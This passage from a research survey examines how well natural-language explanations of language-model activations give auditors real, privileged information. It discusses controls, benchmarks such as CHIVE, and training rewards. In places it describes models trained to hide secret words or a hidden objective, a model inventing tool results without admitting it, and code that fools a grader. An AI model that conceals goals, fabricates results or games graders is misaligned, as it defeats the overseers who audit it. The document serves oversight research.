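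Lek and colleagues allow for this by leaving out predictions of future text and claims about the model's hidden computation. But an NLA sometimes states a prediction as a claim about text the model has already read. The last paragraph of the carrot couplet's explanation gave the final token as "rabbit" followed by a new line. The line ended with "grab it", so a judge would have good reason to mark the claim as false, even though it correctly predicted how Opus 4.6 would end the next line.

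Some of the claims that Lek and colleagues counted as unsupported may be predictions of this kind worded as facts about the source, but it isn't known how many.

A researcher can test a suspected prediction by having the target model continue the passage, say, 20 times. If "rabbit" appears in 15 of the continuations but never in continuations of similar couplets, the word was a good description of what the model was likely to write. If it appears in none of the 20, the claim probably can't be explained as a prediction. The test doesn't help with claims that can only be about earlier text, such as the quoted line about a white jacket.

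Even a confirmed prediction could come from text inversion. The verbalizer could recover "carrot" and "grab it" from the activation and then infer the likely rhyme from those words.

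## Checking whether the information comes from the model's internals

Matching tests and claim checks can't detect text inversion, because they don't show where an explainer got its information. "True-detail" would pass all of them even if someone had shown it the passage.

Privileged information is what someone can learn from a model's internals but not from its input and output. An auditor usually has the transcript already, so an explanation that only restates it adds work and may add errors. The explainer is also a language model, so its explanation may come from its own training rather than from the internals it was given.

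Mutual information extends to this case. Let Y be the fact a reader wants to know, T the transcript and Z the explanation. For someone who has already read the transcript, the explanation adds

I(Y; Z | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, Z)

The transcript shows which passage the model read, so H(Y | T) is 0 for that question. "True-detail" then adds no information, although it gives 3 bits to a reader without the transcript. For a yes/no question, an explanation can add up to 1 bit if the transcript leaves the answer at even odds, but at most 0.47 bits on average if the transcript already makes one answer 90% likely.

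Four controls help to locate the source of an explainer's information:

| Control | Sign of a problem | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Give a model the input text alone | It does as well as the explainer | The input |
| Give the verbalizer an activation from a different text | Its answer stays the same | The question, or a template |
| Explain a network with random weights | Scores barely fall | Patterns already in the text |
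| Teach the target facts that the explainer lacks | The explainer gives other answers | The explainer's own knowledge |

### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) applied the first control to Patchscopes, which reads a single activation, and to the trained verbalizer of Pan and colleagues, which receives the activations of every token at one layer. The target models were Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, and each verbalizer started as a copy of its target.

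The questions came from a benchmark that earlier papers had used to evaluate both methods. For example, the target reads a text that mentions paella and the Balearic Islands, and the verbalizer has to complete "The country of origin for" the dish. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens. For the control, the researchers gave the same model the text and the question but no activations.

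| Target | Text alone | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

These are averages over six kinds of question. With Llama, the trained verbalizer did significantly better than the control on which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76%) and significantly worse on where a dish comes from (45% against 58%). The Patchscopes figure is unstable. Running the same tests one after another instead of on parallel processors raised it from 38% to 49%, which is still well below the control. The control was at a disadvantage, because a model that answers in a chatty style may not reach the answer within 20 tokens.

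The verbalizers never saw the text, so they must have learned about the paella from the activations. But they could have recovered the passage from the activations (text inversion) and then answered as any reader would. To test whether this could explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. Given the activations of every token, this copy reproduced the benchmark texts almost word for word. An ordinary Llama that answered from these reconstructions averaged 64%, the same as the trained verbalizer.

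Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher. They often kept the structure of a sentence but lost its key words. Answers based on the better of two sets of these reconstructions averaged 31%, a little below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question, since the researchers inserted the activation into each of Llama's 32 layers and accepted a correct answer from any of them. With one attempt, it averaged about 10%. These experiments show that inverting text is enough to score highly on this benchmark, though they don't prove that the verbalizers do this.

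The same control works for reconstruction scores. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the passage and no explanation. From this text alone, it reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range of finished NLAs. Unlike Dingeto's reconstructor, which had trained only on explanations, this one had learned to use raw text.

This check matters most for an NLA that quotes the input passage. Bazzani and Mossing built an experimental version that read 12 neighbouring activations at once. Its explanations copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with about 3 for the ordinary version. The experimental version's FVE was about 0.8, so copied text could have accounted for most of its score.

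### Swapping the activation

The second control keeps the explainer and the question the same but changes the activation. An NLA takes no question, so giving it a different activation produces an explanation of a different passage. Matching tests already make that comparison, and the released Qwen NLA passed easily when the other passages were unrelated, so its explanations depend on the activation. This can't rule out text inversion, though, because the passage changes along with the activation.

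The control is more informative for tools that answer questions. If an oracle's answer is that the user is angry, whether the activations come from an angry conversation or a calm one, the idea came from the question. A researcher can ask each question about activations from several unrelated texts and measure how often the oracle gives the same answer.

Li and colleagues tested more directly how the question influences the answer, by adding false suggestions to it. For a target text about a New Zealand coin, the trained verbalizer corrected a tentative suggestion that the official currency was the forint, and gave the New Zealand dollar instead. But when a wrong currency was stated firmly in the question, the verbalizer answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". Rewording a question without changing its meaning also lowered accuracy, by an average of about 4 percentage points for the trained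 verbalizer and 1 for Patchscopes. An auditor who asks an oracle whether the target is hiding something should therefore also ask whether the target is being open, and compare the answers.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so descriptions of its features can't reveal learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks to test feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the version of detection scoring that uses highlighted words.

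The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did relatively worse in the smallest. As a control, the researchers also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. Label scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring could detect a complete absence of structure.

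The random networks probably did well because they treat each word consistently. Every occurrence of "papers" enters the network as the same vector, and the random layers change that vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can then find a feature that fires on "papers", and a label that mentions papers will be true and predict when the feature fires. The label describes a regularity in the text that existed before any training.

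Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the label scores did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features in trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate labels, and these features give the best evidence of something learned.

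Some labels for features in the random networks were also stock text. One feature's strongest examples all contained the token "lat", as in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, but its label was a list of nouns and adjectives in "various contexts".

The study shows that an average label score needs to be compared with the score from a copy of the same model with random weights. Autoencoders may still find something of interest in trained models. Researchers could run the same test on verbalizers. Activations in a random network would still carry a good deal of information about the input, so a verbalizer trained on them might well name the passage's topic.

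### When the target knows something the explainer doesn't

The fourth control changes the facts the target is trained on. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They generated 500 biographies and interviews for each person and trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on them. They then gave the target "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the verbalizer to complete statements about that person.

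The data had three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, so he came from France and liked skiing. In the third, everything was imaginary, so Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played zephyrball. The table gives the share of countries that each method named correctly when the target was a version of Llama.

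| What the target learned | Text alone | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 36% | 72% | 17% |
| Shuffled countries | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Imaginary countries | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A test with shuffled countries undermines the 72% result. Li and colleagues shuffled the countries that the target learned, then scored the trained verbalizer's answers against the original list. The verbalizer named the country that fit the name 94% of the time, although the target had learned a different one, so it was evidently guessing from the name.

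Patchscopes seemed to do better on some shuffled attributes, such as favourite sports (24%) and board games (27%). But an ordinary Llama given no activations scored 19% on both when it also had 32 attempts. The number of popular sports is small, so a model that keeps guessing will often name the right one.

Another possible explanation for the failures is that the activation held little of the information, in which case even a perfect verbalizer would have failed. The target could complete sentences about the imaginary people fairly well, giving the right country 86% of the time, but its activation may not have encoded their countries as it read "My name is". In a later experiment with up to ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the same kind of activation identified the right answer only 18 to 38% of the time. Even if the information was missing, that would not justify the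 verbalizer's confident guesses.

Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch by teaching the verbalizer, but not the target, facts about an imaginary world. The target's activations could then supply a person's name but no facts about that person, so a faithful verbalizer should have reported none. The trained verbalizer still gave the "right" answer 27% of the time on average, and Patchscopes 37%. When the target had learned the facts as well, the figures were 24% and 35%. The verbalizers' scores seem to have depended on the facts they had learned themselves, and hardly at all on whether the target had learned them.

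Oracles and NLAs have nevertheless revealed secret words that appear nowhere in the prompt, including "moon", "ship" and "snow". Two differences between the tasks may explain this. A model trained to keep hinting at "moon" probably represents the word internally as it answers, whereas a model reading a name may not retrieve the person's favourite drink. The explainer has also already learned the word "moon" and only has to detect it, but it has not learned what "Veloria" means.

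### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

These controls use artificial questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help someone who already has the transcript of an ordinary conversation. They built a pipeline called CHIVE, in which an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause.

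In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the two parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers turned each edit of this kind into a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept the true claims whose edits had changed the rate by at least 50 points and the false claims whose edits had changed it by at most 15. A predictor model read the transcript and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times to read Gemma's activations. The tools could not alter the prompt or the activations, since that would come close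 to running the experiment.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 1,294 claims about Gemma, the results were:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
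| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result did not change with a second target model, with more tool calls, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. ALMANACS, a benchmark Mills and colleagues published in 2023, gave a similar result for older kinds of explanation. On average across its topics, none of these explanations helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than having no explanation.

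The tools did affect Opus's verdicts. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to predicting that the edit would make no difference. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One of the losses involved a request about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that the user hadn't mentioned and that Gemma had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, Opus had identified where the name came from and leaned towards the right answer.

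The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already in the transcript. The predictor needed the connection between them. Among 479 true claims, a judge found only 3 for which any explanation the predictor had requested stated that one caused the other. Weaker clues to the connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they largely duplicated the transcript, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

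Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices, whereas audits tend to look for more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent such plans more distinctly. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

### Whether a model explains itself better

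The model itself might also have privileged information about its workings. If so, a model trained to explain its own workings should do better than a different model trained on the same facts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, reports this result.

In one task, the researchers replaced part of Qwen3-8B's activations while it completed a factual sentence, and the explainer had to predict the effect on the model's answer. In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, and the explainer again had to predict the effect. The explainer is counted as correct if it predicts both whether the answer changes and what the new answer is.

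| Task | Qwen explaining Qwen | Llama explaining Qwen | Qwen without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an activation | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Remove a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

The hint task stands out because the explainer reads only text. Qwen probably has an advantage there because it can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong.

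A third task, describing the features of Llama 3.1 8B, provides weaker evidence of private knowledge. The older Llama 3 8B described those features as well as Llama 3.1 did, and both did better than Qwen. Li, Guo and colleagues found that explainers did better when their activations resembled the target's. The larger Llama 3.1 70B also improved a great deal after the researchers trained a mapping from the target's activations to its own. Much of the advantage in this task may therefore come from the explainer's activations having a similar format to the target's.

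Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran the same comparison with the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on claims from CHIVE. They trained each model on about 24,000 claims about itself or about the other. This time, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, and the researchers are unsure why. The advantage in predicting oneself may be fragile, since an earlier study of hints with other models did not find it. It may also take more data to appear when the behaviours are so varied, because both models first have to learn how the target generally behaves.

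The advantage that Li, Guo and colleagues found creates a problem for verbalizers. Most verbalizers start as copies of the target, so one that ignores the activation and answers from its own knowledge will often be right about the target too. It will be wrong when the target has learned something new after the copy was made, as with the shuffled countries, which is also when an auditor most needs the explanation.

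### Questions the transcript leaves open

Tools that read activations have done much better at finding secrets that researchers planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and the agents used an NLA to help discover it without access to the training data. The oracle's success with secret words is similar. In both cases, H(Y | T) is large because the model has learned to keep the answer out of its output, so an auditor can look for ideas in the explanations that appear nowhere in the conversation. This strategy fails in the CHIVE experiments because the cause of the behaviour is an ordinary part of the prompt.

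Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite work showing that training on a narrow task leaves clear traces in a model's activations, and that results depend heavily on how researchers did the training. An objective that a model acquired during normal training might be harder to find.

An explanation can add information only if the transcript leaves a question open, but an open question isn't enough. With the transcript alone, Opus reached an AUROC of about 0.81 on the CHIVE claims and was still wrong about a quarter of them, so the tools had room to help. They could help only if the activations contained the missing fact and the explanation stated it. Denamganaï's lineups didn't test for this because the transcript settled every claim in them.

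Bazzani and Mossing's evaluation of misleading hints, from November 2026, tests whether a judge can tell if a hint caused a model's mistake. Qwen3-8B sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a symbol beside the right option, then one with the symbol beside a wrong option. If it picks that wrong option, the researchers ask again without the symbol. Sometimes Qwen then answers correctly, which means the symbol had misled it, and sometimes it repeats the same mistake. The two kinds of transcript look alike, and the researchers matched them for difficulty, so the transcript largely doesn't reveal whether the symbol misled Qwen. The judge has to decide from the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last symbol.

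Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps of NLA training, even with changes to the NLA that helped on other tests. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise, which would fit the CHIVE result.

Whether a transcript is enough to answer a question also depends on who reads it. The model's weights and the text together determine every activation, so a reader with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could work out everything the activation contains. V-information is therefore the more useful measure for real readers, whose computing power is limited.

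Another of the November evaluations shows how much the choice of reader matters. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts, old books and English essays, removed any that gave away the answer, and asked Qwen3-8B for the blogger's age group, the book's historical period or the essayist's native language. They gave Qwen either the document or NLA explanations of 4 to 8 activations from the document. Qwen did better with the explanations under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. It had extracted information about the author that its direct answers didn't reflect.

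Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate with the documents alone than Qwen was with either source. So the documents already contained the evidence, but Qwen needed help to use it. An auditor with access to a stronger model would do better to have that model read the transcript. The explanations would be more valuable when the target is the strongest model available.

In a third evaluation, Qwen has to look up a fact with a broken tool and sometimes invents the result without admitting it. The transcript shows that the tool failed and that Qwen invented the result, but not whether Qwen internally represented the result as invented. Some explanations of the invented text described it in terms such as "mock license records". A judge found such signs in only about 1% of transcripts with no fabrication. The rate for fabricated transcripts varied so much between training runs that Bazzani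 and Mossing did not use it to compare NLAs.

Real audits often include claims about what a model knew or believed, and these claims often imply that the knowledge or belief caused the model's behavior. As Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note in a blog post about their study, being told that a model considered a permissions bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the permissions alone. The CHIVE results give little reason to rely on an explanation to tell us what the model would otherwise have done.

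Auditors also use NLAs to suggest causes they might not have thought of. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues checked four examples that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published, including the English prompts that drew Russian replies and the planned rhyme with "rabbit". They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning its cause and asked for five hypotheses. The cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three hypotheses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every example, and usually in all 10. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An NLA could also still help auditors choose among the hypotheses, because they can't tell from the list alone which one is right.

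Most of the case studies in Anthropic's published model audits lack the same comparison, so it is generally unclear how much evidence the tools added. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues recommend that future audits separate what a reader could see in the transcript from what only the tool revealed.

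## Making explanations more specific

When tests show that explanations are generic or invented, the cause may be how the explainer generates text, the reward it was trained on, or an activation that lacks the relevant detail. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, if the activation lacks the detail, pushing the explainer to be more specific only produces guesses.

### Choosing the most distinctive description

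The easiest way to make explanations more specific is to generate several candidate descriptions and change how the tool chooses among them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) does this for neurons in image models. One neuron responded to text on screens, but a person who saw the images that activated it described them simply as "text".

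Their method, MILAN, represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. One model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe those examples E with the words d. Another estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the same words for any neuron. Both learned from 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for about 20,000 neurons. MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

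pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Mutual information is the average of this quantity over all instances and descriptions. A phrase that people would use equally often for every neuron scores 0.

Suppose 20% of people would describe the screen neuron's images as "text" and 10% as "text on screens". Across all neurons, people use "text" 5% of the time and "text on screens" 0.1% of the time. "Text" is the more probable description of this neuron's images, but its pointwise mutual information is only log₂ (0.2 / 0.05) = 2 bits. "Text on screens" ranks higher by this measure, with log₂ (0.1 / 0.001) ≈ 6.6 bits.

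The same penalty can favour odd wording. Suppose one person in 10,000 would write "glyphs on monitors" for these images, and one in five million would write it for a random neuron. The phrase then scores 9 bits, more than either sensible description, because almost nobody uses it and its p(d) is tiny. Hernandez and colleagues found that the full penalty produced disfluent text, since it discourages common words such as "the". They multiplied the penalty by a weight λ of 0.2 and applied it only to 50 candidates that already had a high p(d | E).

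| Candidate | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 0.2 | Full penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text" | **−2.32** | −1.46 | 2.00 |
| "text on screens" | −3.32 | **−1.33** | 6.64 |
| "glyphs on monitors" | −13.29 | −8.84 | **8.97** |

On four networks that MILAN had not trained on, its labels had a BERTScore similarity to human labels of 0.31 to 0.38. Choosing the most probable description instead gave 0.27 to 0.34, so the penalty helped on every network, though only slightly on one.

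The people who labelled those networks agreed with each other less, at 0.17 to 0.27. A short, typical phrase can resemble several people's descriptions more than those descriptions resemble one another, so agreement with people is weak evidence of specificity. An appendix to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that MILAN's labels averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while the human labels averaged 4.5 words and used about 4,600.

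MILAN did less well in a later test, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024). *CoSy* used an image generator to draw pictures from each label, then measured how often the neuron responded more strongly to these pictures than to ordinary images. Random labels would score about 0.5. MILAN's averages on six networks ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, while two other methods scored 0.73 to 0.96. The test may be somewhat unfair to MILAN, because its labels included "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw.

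Broad labels can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a network on images that often had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on images with misleading names. Deleting 13 neurons that MILAN had labelled as responding to text, words or letters raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%.

Pointwise mutual information doesn't measure whether an explanation is true either, so "False-detail" would still get the full 3 bits. MILAN has some protection against this because its p(d | E) comes from people who saw the images, but an NLA's own output probabilities would offer none.

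### Training labels on the activations they predict

Choosing among candidates works only if one of them is good. *SAEExplainer*, from June 2026, instead trains the explainer to write better feature labels. The explainer first learns to imitate existing labels from Neuronpedia, then writes several candidates for each new feature. A language model writes texts that fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation across those texts when the target model processes them.

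The explainer then trains on pairs of labels for the same feature, learning to prefer the higher-scoring one. The rejected label is usually the best of those that scored clearly lower, so it tends to be plausible. The improved explainer then writes new candidates, and the process repeats.

One feature responds to HTML tags for superscript text. The explainer's first label was "HTML tags and their attributes", and texts written from it never activated the feature. After one round, the label named the opening tag for a table footnote, which was more specific, but texts written from it still never activated the feature. After the second round, the label named the superscript tags, and every text written from it activated the feature.

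On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, texts written from the finished explainer's labels activated the right feature 58% of the time, compared with 56% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Using a stronger labelling model therefore gave most of the same improvement over the default labels.

This success rate measures nearly the same thing as the training reward, so it was likely to improve. It rose by 26% after the first round of preference training, while a score for whether the label captures the feature's effect on the model's output rose by only 5 percentage points. The lower collision rate reported earlier is better evidence of specificity than the success rate, because the reward never compared the labels of different features.

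Another weakness of the reward is that it counts only the highest activation. A label that is far too broad can score well if one text happens to include the right trigger, and a label that is too narrow can score well if it names only the strongest trigger. One label described film titles containing the word "Hates". A text listing three such titles activated the feature at 12.4, more than four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's stored examples. This shows only that the label describes a strong trigger, although the paper presents it as confirmation of the label. A researcher would need a detection test on ordinary text to learn whether the feature also fires on "hates" outside film titles.

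### Modelling every activation that an explanation allows

The standard NLA reward can miss true information because the reconstructor has to give a single estimate, as the example with four directions showed. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues introduced Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation.

The software first mixes the rescaled activation x with random noise ε to make x_λ = a x + b ε, where a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor receives this noisy activation and the explanation z, and predicts the noise. If the noisy activation could have come from either of two originals, an explanation that rules one out makes the prediction more accurate. The verbalizer's reward is

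R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ, z)‖² dλ

where ε̂ is the predicted noise and E averages over random draws of ε. The variable λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, a²/b², and the integral runs from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost no noise). Smaller errors give a higher reward.

Intermediate noise levels matter most. With hardly any noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without the text. When the input is almost all noise, its best prediction again depends only on the average of the remaining possibilities. Between these extremes, "horizontal" scores about 1 bit higher than an empty explanation, which matches the information it carries.

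Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three models. They used the source questions and ten-way continuation test described earlier. They also tested whether a reader could use an explanation to predict if the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

| Target and method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects | Source questions | Continuation | Response type |
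|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 96.6% | 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 96.2% | 84.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 95.4% | 69.6 |

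The response-type column gives an F1 score out of 100, which combines precision and recall for the three responses. Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points while answers to the source questions stayed about as accurate. Predictions of the target's response improved for Gemma but got worse for Qwen and Apertus.

Flow-NLA's lower error rate doesn't seem to come mainly from vagueness, although an explainer can lower its error rate that way. On the questions about pairs of similar texts, Flow-NLA did as well as the standard method for Apertus and only slightly worse for the other two models.

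Standard training raised the share of unsupported claims, whereas Flow-NLA kept it near or below its level at the end of the warm start. Most of Flow-NLA's claims still lack support, and the new reward does not compare them with the source. The mathematics explains why the reward credits more information, but not why the explanations contain fewer invented claims. Flow-NLA also differed from standard training by scoring explanations with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor instead of its latest version. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the setup limit how much they can attribute to the reward alone.

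### Giving the verbalizer more to read

A better reward for describing one activation won't recover detail that is in another layer or at an earlier token. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing modified NLAs for Qwen3-8B so that the verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, though the reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24. This helped the verbalizer name secret words that were easier to read from early layers. It also helped with concepts inserted at layer 12, which is unsurprising because the verbalizer now received activations from that layer.

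They then added a learned weighted average of the activations at all earlier tokens. The explanations became better at revealing when a book was written but changed little on the other tests. Feeding in neighbouring activations separately had a similar benefit but encouraged the copying described earlier.

To cover long transcripts with less compute, the researchers also trained a version on averages of up to 256 consecutive activations. Averaging dilutes anything that appears at only one token. The secret word was clearest at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider averages hid it. Signs that Qwen had invented a result became easier to find as the window widened, until it extended beyond the invented passage.

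Another option is to subtract what two models have in common. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the difference between the activations of models trained to hide a secret word and those of the original model. The explanations revealed the word for most of the models. Reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, including for models left out of that training. This works only if the auditor has a suitable original model for comparison.

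### Rewarding true claims without encouraging vagueness

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding truth directly. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and four continuations sampled from Qwen, then scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but the explanations became vague. For a text about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA's explanation included false links to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The version trained for truth produced "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language", which fits the text but names no university.

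This happened even though Claude had instructions to give vague statements almost no credit. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a correct detail earns one point, a false one loses one, and a vague statement earns nothing. An explainer whose details are right 24% of the time, like the NLA for Opus 4.6, would lose about half a point on average for each detail it stated, so it would score higher by leaving them out.

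Using the truth reward for only 50 steps, after 500 ordinary steps, worked better. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. But the explanations became somewhat worse at revealing inserted concepts.

The improved NLA combined this short phase with the extra layers and earlier tokens. It beat the ordinary NLA on most evaluations, but not on the test of misleading hints or at revealing a blogger's age group. The age result may be because the activations contain little information about age.

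Longer training does not reliably make explanations more specific, because some auditing scores fall while reconstruction is still improving. An auditor should therefore save several checkpoints and choose one by testing them on the kind of question they need to answer.

When the activation lacks a detail, the remaining option is to change the target model. Dingeto proposes RECAP, which trains the target together with small linear predictors so that chosen facts stay readable in its activations. In his artificial stories, new verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, independent probes could read the chosen facts reliably, but verbalizers stated them correctly only 44 to 46% of the time. RECAP also requires the developer to choose the facts in advance and retrain the model, so it can't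 help audit a finished model.

### Training against false rivals

None of these NLA rewards measures whether an explanation fits the activation better than a similar false one. Denamganaï proposes adding this comparison to the training objective. In a typical version, the model incurs a loss until the true explanation scores higher than the best false one by a set margin. Researchers could add the comparison before, during or after ordinary training, and Denamganaï suggests starting with the released NLAs.

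Denamganaï hasn't tried this, and no one else appears to have published a trial. The closest existing method, SAEExplainer's use of plausible but weaker labels, applies to features rather than single activations.

A trial would need explanations that are known to be true. Denamganaï's experiment treated the NLA's own explanations as true, but training on that assumption would reward many of the fabricated claims it was meant to remove. Explanations checked against the source text would be safer, although they would be limited to claims that can be checked this way. The false explanations would also need to match the true ones in style, or the model could learn to tell them apart by style without learning anything about the activation.

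### Keeping a test out of training

Once a score is used as a training reward, a high value is weaker evidence that the explanations improved, because training aims to raise the score itself. Kopf and colleagues point out this problem for INVERT, one of the methods that outscored MILAN. INVERT chooses labels using the same kind of ranking score that CoSy reports. On that score, it did better than its closest rival, CLIP-Dissect, on four of the six networks and tied on a fifth. When measured by the difference in average activation, CLIP-Dissect did better on five of the six.

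In a clearer case, Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

An early version of Flow-NLA used a reward that compared the real activation with 16 samples from the reconstructor. FVE rose from 32% to 50%, but a separate check showed that the samples had become too alike. Outside the activations' main directions of variation, the samples' variance fell from 96% to 78% of the real activations' variance. Lek and colleagues therefore replaced the reward.

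The held-back test should use a different reader as well as different texts. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the truth reward and later judged whether claims were accurate, so some of the measured improvement could come from the verbalizer learning what that judge accepts. The lower rate of unsupported claims in the Flow-NLA experiments is stronger evidence because the judge played no part in the reward.

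The most useful test to hold back depends on how the reward can go wrong:

| Score used for training or selection | Test to hold back |
|---|---|
| Pointwise mutual information | Whether the unit responds to new examples of the description |
| Highest activation on texts written from a label | Detection on ordinary passages, including some where similar features fire |
| Reconstruction or noise prediction | A claim check, and matching by a reader that didn't train with the verbalizer |
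| A judge's score for true claims | Matching against hard negatives, and a claim check by another judge |
| Preference for true accounts over false rivals | Rivals written by a different model about different kinds of detail |

A probe that reads the activation directly can be especially hard to fool. Dingeto had an adversary edit false explanations to raise their reconstruction score while keeping them false, which removed about 87% of the penalty for being false. An independent probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time in the Pythia model trained with RECAP, but did no better than chance in the ordinary model.

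Researchers can also overfit to a held-back test without training on it. If they try ten rewards and publish the one with the best test result, part of its lead may be luck, because they used the test to choose it. The final comparison then needs new texts and a reader that they didn't use in making that choice.
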